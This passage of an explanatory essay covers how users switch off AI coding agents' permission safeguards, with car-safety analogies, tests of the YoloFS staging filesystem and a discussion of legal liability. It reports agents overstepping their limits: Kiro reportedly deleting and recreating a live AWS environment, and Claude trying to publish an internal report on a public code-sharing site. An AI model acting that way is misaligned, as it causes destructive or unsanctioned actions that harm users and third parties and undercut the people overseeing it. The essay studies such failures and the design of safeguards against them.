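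But effort explains only part of the differences in the table. Drivers controlled both kinds of speed warning through menus, and many more had the silent one on. The 14 percent figure also isn't an opt-out rate. According to one Mazda owner's manual, the car came with speed warnings off, and only 2 percent of the Mazdas in the study had the audible warning on. The other Mazda drivers may have kept the default.

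In a similar study in 2016, only 51 percent of vehicles had their lane system on. By the newer study, carmakers had moved many of the controls into menus, but they had also replaced beeps with vibrations and warnings with gentle steering. The newer sample also included many Mazdas and Volvos, whose drivers tend to leave these systems on. The change to steering is the most relevant to agents, because a system that corrects the car requires less of the driver than one that only beeps, much as a sandbox or automatic check requires less of a developer than a permission prompt.

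### How long the change lasts

New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers when they exceed the speed limit or helps them keep to it. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, drivers can switch the system off for the current journey, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

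This protects people who switch a safeguard off for one job and then forget about it. Suppose a developer turns on bypass mode in a share *a* of the sessions that would otherwise start with the safeguard on. If the setting persists, she remembers to undo it in a share *b* of the sessions that would otherwise start in bypass mode. In the long run:

share of sessions protected if the setting persists = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

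share of sessions protected if the safeguard returns each time = 1 − *a*

If *a* and *b* are both 5 percent, the safeguard is on in half of her sessions when the setting persists and in 95 percent when it turns back on each session. With a persistent setting, a reminder that raised *b* to 30 percent would increase the share to 86 percent. The returning safeguard would lose its advantage over a persistent setting without a reminder only if it annoyed her so much that she switched it off in at least half of her sessions.

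Claude Code lets users switch off safeguards for one session or indefinitely. The bypass flag applies only to the session it starts, but users can also save bypass mode as their default, and a "don't ask again" rule lasts until somebody deletes it. When Wang and colleagues complain that permissions only widen, they are mainly objecting to how long permissions last.

The IIHS study can't show how well automatic return works, because it covered only systems that keep the driver's last setting. It offers weak evidence that opt-outs accumulate. The lane system was 2 percent less likely to be on for every additional 10,000 miles on the odometer, but the evidence is weak because the system was also 2 percent more likely to be on for each additional year of age.

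### Who may use the switch

An employer can take the decision away from employees who find the safeguard annoying. Companies could enforce the strictest Windows 7 setting on their employees' computers. In Claude Code, administrators can choose the default mode for everyone's sessions, disable auto mode or remove bypass mode. Anthropic reports that the company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Employees can still switch away from a default, so an employer who wants to prevent that also has to remove the looser modes.

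Letting only an administrator switch off a safeguard does little for people who administer their own machines. In 2008, about 75 percent of Windows computers had a single account with full administrator rights. Freelancers, students and the founders of small companies are in the same position today, because they have no separate administrator to control the setting.

Malicious software or an attacker may change a setting, as well as the user. Testers of Windows 7 complained that the new default didn't require approval for changes to the setting that controls approval prompts. Microsoft initially defended the design but soon agreed to add a prompt (Prince, 2009, *Microsoft Agrees to Additional Windows 7 UAC Change to Address Concerns*). The extra prompt barely inconveniences users, because they rarely change the setting.

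### What still works when the safeguard is off

Many newer cars don't let drivers disable automatic emergency braking. Ford makes an exception for its F-150 pickup, because owners may fit a snowplow or other equipment to the front bumper. In the IIHS study, 14 percent of F-150s had the system off. A maker that allows no exceptions has to be confident that the safeguard is almost never wrong, and agent makers can rarely be that confident.

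Agent makers can still keep a few narrow limits in place. Claude Code's bypass mode keeps its deny rules, its deletion prompts and the user's "ask" rules. With an optional setting, it also prompts the user before running shell commands that Claude Code can't analyze or recognizes as reading files outside the working folders. These limits interrupt people much less than a prompt for every command, so users have less reason to remove them.

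Anthropic calls auto mode's rule against sending private data to outsiders a "hard deny" because it applies even if the user asks. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

A user who wants to take an action that a hard deny blocks can run the command themselves or leave auto mode. Hard denies therefore stop the agent but not its user, unless an employer has removed the other modes. That seems sensible for someone working alone, who can still do the job but has to make a separate decision about that one action.

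### Letting the agent act and reviewing the changes later

People would have less reason to look for the off switch if the safeguard seldom interrupted them. YoloFS, the filesystem that asks about access to a login key instead of about `cargo build`, achieves this mainly by making file changes reversible. Zhong and colleagues combined three mechanisms:

- **Staging.** When the agent changes, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version and keeps working. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.
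- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier state if something looks wrong.
- **Permission by path.** For accesses that need a decision in advance, such as reading a password, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that particular file or folder. If nobody answers in time, it refuses.

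The user can attach a rule to any folder, such as "allow everything", "allow only reading" or "ask before changes". The rule applies whichever command the agent uses, and the user can tighten or delete it at any time. Wang and colleagues found that commercial products lacked this two-way adjustment.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. The agents received no instructions to watch for damage.

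| Agent | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage itself in 8; left it for the user to review in 3 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11, without showing the hidden effects |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 |

With YoloFS, Claude noticed that the error checker had deleted two files, thought this was unusual for such a tool, and restored the earlier snapshot. In the three cases it didn't correct, the damage looked like part of the task. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and Claude thought this was normal.

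Eight successes in 11 tasks are consistent with a true success rate of about 43 to 90 percent. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. The outcome of the other three tasks depends on the user, and the experiment didn't include real users. If people caught damage in the final review as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, YoloFS would prevent lasting damage in about 76 percent of such tasks. If they did as well as the volunteers who saw consequences in plain language, the figure would be about 93 percent. The second figure may be closer, since the review lists deleted files by name, but users facing a long list after a day's work could go back to approving without reading.

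On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. With YoloFS, the user had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Inside the project folder, the average fell from 0.8 to zero. Codex also averaged 0.4 because of its sandbox, so staging isn't the only way to reduce prompts. Claude Code has since made auto mode its default, so the reduction for a typical user would now be smaller.

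YoloFS can restore files but can't undo a leaked secret, so protecting secrets depends on the user refusing access beforehand. By default, YoloFS asks about the home directory but not about files inside the project, where developers often keep passwords too. Staging also can't reverse anything outside the filesystem, such as the deletion of a database on a remote server.

### When a strict switch backfires

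In August 1973, US regulators began requiring new cars to have a seat-belt interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that observers in several cities found 59 percent of drivers wearing belts in cars with interlocks, compared with 28 percent in the previous year's cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. Another study found 67 and 28 percent.

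The gains faded as drivers disconnected the system or found ways around it. Some had good reason to be annoyed, since a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. In 1974, Congress barred regulators from requiring interlocks and let drivers and dealers remove the ones already installed.

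Congress also banned any requirement for continuous buzzers. Regulators settled for a reminder that lasted four to eight seconds, which had no measurable effect. In a study of rental cars, 13.1 percent of drivers with an eight-second reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those without one. That weak standard was still in force 30 years later. The backlash against the strictest design had also ruled out a milder one that might have lasted.

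Later research suggests that the milder design would have worked. IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019) describes tests with drivers who only sometimes wore belts and had recently received a ticket. A chime lasting 100 seconds, a chime that continued until the driver buckled up and an interlock that limited speed to 15 miles per hour all raised belt use by 30 to 34 percent, compared with a brief, intermittent chime. The institute's researchers explain that a persistent reminder is enough for the many people who forget, while those determined not to wear a belt can get around an interlock by buckling it behind their backs.

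An agent could keep reminding users that its permission prompts are off, as a car chimes until the driver buckles up. This would help people who had forgotten to turn the prompts back on, but probably not those who had left them off deliberately. A driver can end the chime by buckling up once, whereas a developer who turns the prompts back on has to keep answering them.

People also tamper more with things they own. Before the interlock rule, drivers wore seat belts on about half of their trips in rental cars with reminders, compared with 23 percent in rental cars without reminders. Similar reminders had no detectable effect in privately owned cars, partly because owners were more likely to disable them. This suggests that a strict switch will work better on a company laptop than on a developer's own machine.

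A developer can also respond to a strict switch by moving to a less protective agent. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions, 75 with the safeguard on and 25 in bypass mode. The company then removes bypass mode, and 10 of those 25 actions now happen with the safeguard on while 15 move to a product with no protection. Coverage rises from 75 to 85 percent, but the 15 actions that moved lose the limits that still applied in bypass mode.

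Let *r* be the safeguard's catch rate and *f* the share of dangerous actions that bypass mode's remaining limits stop. The company used to stop 75*r* + 25*f* actions and now stops 85*r*, so removing bypass mode helps if *f* is less than 0.4 × *r* and does harm if *f* is greater. For an automatic check that stops 83 percent of dangerous actions, that threshold is about a third. For a shell prompt that stops 13.6 percent, it is about 5 percent.

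Strict switches therefore make the most sense for safeguards that work well and rarely get in the way. Locking people into frequent, hard-to-read prompts would add little protection and give them a strong reason to leave.

Nobody has published figures on how many developers respond to a lock by changing products, or how often they override each safeguard. The EU's speed-assistance rules (EUR-Lex, 2023) require carmakers to report the share of driving time or distance with the system on and off, and how often drivers override the speed limit it detects. Agent companies could similarly report the share of actions in each permission mode and the share of blocked actions that users then allow. Comparing those figures before and after a change to the switch would show whether the new design had raised coverage within the product. Finding the people who had left would require surveys or employers'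 records.

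## Who is held responsible after a user opts out

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down after work involving Kiro, the company's coding agent. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

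Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It added that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action.

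Parts of the story remain in dispute. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times reported a second incident involving a different Amazon coding tool. Amazon calls the claim that the second incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

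Neither side's account shows that anyone had switched off Kiro's prompts. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", but that could mean they had turned the prompts off, granted a standing permission or approved everything without looking. Amazon says the problem was that the engineer had too much access. Narrower access could have limited the damage whether or not Kiro asked for approval.

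Afterward, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and, according to The Decoder, also trained staff. A company can blame a mistake on an employee and still make it harder to repeat, so these measures are compatible with the claim of user error, though The Decoder finds them hard to reconcile with it. But the term "user error" leaves unclear whose error it was, because the person who runs an agent may not be the person who set up its access.

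Amazon was more forthcoming about separate outages in its online store in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents and that, according to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. It blames that incident on user error too, but says its own systems let the error do more damage than they should have.

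### The moral crumple zone

Critics can argue that an off switch shifts the blame for an accident without making the accident less likely. A vendor ships its agent with the prompts on, many users turn them off, and after an accident the vendor can say that the prompts were on by default. In the earlier formula, shifting blame changes the remaining harm only if it changes someone's behavior.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives this pattern its best-known name. A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

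One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The software failed to recognize the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet the local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and wouldn't rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The driver may well have been careless, since investigators asked whether she had been watching a video. But Elish objects that the attention on her hid the decisions of people who had at least as much control over the car.

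The closest match to an approval prompt is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, which would have required the driver to "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. A click like that makes the driver responsible for the maneuver, even if the car alone judged whether it was safe.

The moral crumple zone is a stronger objection to blaming users who keep the prompts on than to blaming those who opt out. A developer who approves `cargo build` and loses a login key is in much the same position as the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank and made bad decisions because of misleading instruments. A developer who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` has much more control, at least over whether the safeguard is on.

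Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicized accident, when few facts are available.

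Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, but she warns that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. This seems especially likely for someone who switched off a safeguard and then lost their files.

### The case for holding the user responsible

A developer who knows what bypass mode does can reasonably decide that a free morning is worth a small chance of losing a project. If vendors had to pay for those losses, they would probably remove the switch, and people who use it safely in a disposable container would lose a useful tool so that others could avoid the consequences of their own choices.

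Responsibility may also make people careful. A developer who expects to answer for a deleted database has a reason to check which credentials the agent holds, but that reason disappears if someone else is always held responsible. Elish agrees that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because nobody can hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error, not the designer's.

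The argument about consent works only if the user understood the risk. The name of the bypass flag is a clear warning, but a rule that allows `Bash(python *)` permits almost as much without one.

The argument that legal responsibility makes users more careful is weaker when the damage is to their own machine. Developers who use agents already bear nearly all of that loss, and many still approve commands without reading them, so holding them responsible as well is unlikely to change much. Legal responsibility should make more difference when the damage falls on somebody else, because without it the user might pay nothing.

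### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

One way to decide between these arguments is to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose a million people use an agent that wipes 1,000 home directories a year, at a cost of $2,000 each. The vendor could prevent this with a $500,000 change to its program. Users could also prevent it by each spending ten minutes on their settings, which costs $10 per person at $60 an hour.

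| Who takes the precaution | Cost of the precaution | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | $500,000 | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Every user | $10 million | $2 million | −$8 million |

Each user faces an average loss of $2 a year, so even a perfectly informed and careful user wouldn't spend $10 to avoid that loss. Leaving the losses with users would therefore prevent no accidents in this example, while making the vendor pay for them would give it a reason to fix the program.

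Who is best placed to prevent an accident depends on the kind of accident. A vendor can recognize a command that deletes the home directory, but it can't easily tell the password for a test database from the password for a live one, whereas the developer usually can. In a company, whoever grants access may be able to take the easiest precaution. Amazon's new peer review rule is an example, since no individual engineer could have imposed it on everyone else. Hosting providers can help too, for example by refusing single-request deletions like the one that hit PocketOS.

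A rule that always blames either the person who opted out or the vendor would be inefficient. Opting out can change who is best placed to prevent an accident. Once a developer has turned off the prompts on a machine with live credentials, removing those credentials may be the easiest precaution left, and only the developer or employer can do that.

### When the victim never opted out

Consent covers only the risks that people accept for themselves. If an agent in bypass mode deletes a colleague's work or a customer's records, the victim had no say in the settings, probably didn't know about them, and had no chance to make a backup.

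The user's consent to switching off a safeguard can affect how the user and the vendor split the cost of any damage, but it gives neither of them a good reason to leave the victim unpaid. The victim may also struggle to collect, because the user may be a freelance developer who can't pay for a company's lost database. An employer or vendor usually has more money or insurance, but being able to pay doesn't put them at fault.

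Software companies commonly sell their products "as is" and cap the damages they will pay. A vendor can also write into its terms that the customer is responsible for whatever the agent does. AWS took a similar position in its statement to The Decoder, saying that Kiro "puts developers in control" because users configure which actions it can take. A contract term like this may settle a dispute between the vendor and a customer who agreed to it, if the law allows it, but it can't by itself remove the rights of a third party who never agreed.

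### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) limits what vendors can achieve with such terms. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text stated, and EU countries must adopt matching national laws by 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. An agent already on sale could still come under the new rules if a software update is large enough to count as a substantial modification, because a substantially modified product is treated as new.

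The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product. Its recitals, or explanatory passages, make clear that this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The rules do not cover free, open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, which for an agent might include records of what it did. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works internally.

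A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the recitals, this includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's loss of concentration. That could matter a lot for approval prompts, because a vendor that has warned about approval fatigue would struggle to argue that a user clicking without reading was unforeseeable. Opting out is foreseeable too, since Anthropic has measured how often users do it.

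Foreseeable misuse doesn't automatically make a product defective. A vendor could argue that the public can't expect an agent to be safe after its user deliberately switches off its protection, especially if the switch carries a clear warning. But under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A court would probably have to look at what the agent did in bypass mode. Deleting a home directory because of a stray tilde looks more like a defect than carrying out a risky command the user requested.

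If the product is defective, the directive may leave the person who opted out with less compensation than others harmed by it. A court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, but it may not reduce the maker's liability because of something a third party did. Suppose a defective agent in bypass mode destroys €10,000 worth of its user's private data and €10,000 worth of a houseguest's. If the court finds the user 60 percent at fault, the user might receive €4,000. The houseguest would still be entitled to €10,000 from the maker, because the user is a third party to that claim. The maker could then try to recover part of it from the user under national law.

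The maker can't use a contract to limit or exclude this liability toward the injured person. A clause making the user responsible for everything the agent does would therefore not defeat a valid claim, even if the user clicked to accept it.

However, the directive leaves out most of the losses that coding agents cause. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Covered if a defect caused it? |
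|---|---|
| A person's physical injury | Yes |
| Family photos deleted from a home computer | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| The same photos, if the owner has a free backup | Usually no financial loss to claim |
| A freelancer's project files | No, because they are used for work |
| Personal files also used for work | No |
| A company's live database | No |
| A leaked password or private message | Not by itself |
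| Money spent on an unwanted purchase | Not by itself |

A company like PocketOS, or a developer whose agent discarded a week of paid work, would have to rely on contracts or other national laws. People whose private information leaks may have claims under data protection law. The directive gives the strongest protection to home users, but most known accidents with agents have happened to people writing software.

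### New York's machine-guard cases

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem in factories, where owners remove safety guards that slow down work. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has drawn distinctions that could matter for AI agents.

*Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), a New York Court of Appeals case, involved a 17-year-old worker who injured his hand in a plastic molding machine. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted a safety gate that covered the molds, and the machine wouldn't run with the gate open. The worker's employer wanted to mold beads onto a continuous cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate, and his hand went through the hole.

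A jury put 40 percent of the liability on the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, but the Court of Appeals dismissed the claim. It held that a manufacturer isn't responsible when someone else substantially alters a safe product and destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The majority thought a broader rule would make companies liable for every injury involving their products.

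Judge Fuchsberg dissented. Reed-Prentice had seen the same hole in the employer's earlier machines and knew that this one couldn't do the job without it. The employer had repeatedly asked for a safer design. According to expert testimony, one solution would have cost $200 and another $400 to $500, less than 2 percent of the machine's $28,000 price. The majority's rule therefore doesn't always place liability on the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. It also left the worker with little recourse, since workers' compensation law often bars employees from suing their employers.

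Six years later, the court refused to extend that rule to a guard designed to be removable. Pablo Lopez was operating a forklift without its overhead guard, which his employer had removed, when a large roll of paper fell on his head and paralyzed him. The lower court, the New York Appellate Division, had sent the claim to trial in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985) because the guard was easy to remove and the forklift was more versatile without it. It also left the jury to decide whether Lopez was at fault for allegedly breaking a company rule against using unguarded forklifts to move pallets indoors.

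In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals affirmed that decision, citing evidence that the maker had purposely designed the forklift to work without the guard. The court held only that a jury should decide whether the forklift was reasonably safe as sold, not that the maker was liable.

Later courts have kept that exception narrow. In *Aviles v. Eagle Picher*, the New York Appellate Division (1990) refused to apply it to a conveyor whose guards were permanently attached. The New York Appellate Digest describes another forklift case, in which the owner had disabled a safety switch. The court dismissed the product liability claim against the maker but let the negligence claim against the owner continue.

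In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the Court of Appeals repeated that manufacturers don't have to guarantee that later owners won't adapt a machine to their own uses. But it held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of the danger of using a machine without its guard, even when the *Robinson* rule defeats a design claim.

The most suggestive case for agents is *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 2014. A farmer bought a post-hole digger, and after several years of use its plastic safety shield was too broken to stay on. He removed the shield and didn't buy a $40 replacement because he thought it would break too. He later lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter was helping when the machine caught her jacket and severed her arm.

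The jury awarded her about $8.8 million and assigned 67 percent of the liability to the companies that made, distributed and sold the machine, 30 percent to the farmer and 3 percent to her stepfather. The Court of Appeals upheld the judgment. The companies argued that the farmer had made a safe machine dangerous, but she had evidence that the shield couldn't withstand ordinary use.

### How these cases might apply to agents

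A developer who rewrites an agent's program to remove a safety check resembles the employer in *Robinson*, but one who turns on bypass mode looks more like the employer in *Lopez*, because the vendor built the agent to run without its prompts. The vendor could defend the switch by pointing to its legitimate uses in containers, the warnings that come with it and the controls available to employers. A jury would have to weigh those against the likelihood of harm and also consider the cost of a safer design.

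*Hoover* suggests that a victim could also claim the safeguard was defective from the start, like a shield that breaks in normal use, if ordinary use wears out people's attention until they stop reading prompts or switch them off. Anthropic's finding that testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on would support that claim. The comparison with a broken shield is imperfect because a user can choose to pay attention again.

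These distinctions could also reward the wrong design. A vendor that offers a clearly labeled off switch might have to face a jury, while one that offers none could blame any user who found a way around the prompts. Yet a labeled switch can leave some limits in place when a user's own workaround might remove them all.

Warnings would probably help vendors more against claims by users than against claims by other victims. A user who types a flag containing the word "dangerously" can hardly claim they weren't warned, while a customer whose data the agent deletes never saw the flag. But in *Hoover*, where a label on the machine warned against operating it with a shield missing, the trial court dismissed the girl's failure-to-warn claim and let her design claim proceed.

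Courts don't appear to have applied any of these rulings to an AI agent. A New York court would first have to decide whether the agent counts as a product. It would also have to consider the type of loss, because the guard cases involved serious physical injuries and American product liability law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. It's unclear whether clicking "approve" on an unreadable command would count as the user's fault, or how much weight a log of such clicks should carry.

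When a user approves a command and it does damage, the vendor can point to the approval. In auto mode, the vendor's own model approves the command, and if the vendor made that mode the default, it can't blame a user for the approval. The vendor could still argue that the request was vague or that the user had given the agent too much access, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, but it would have a harder time blaming the user for the failed check.
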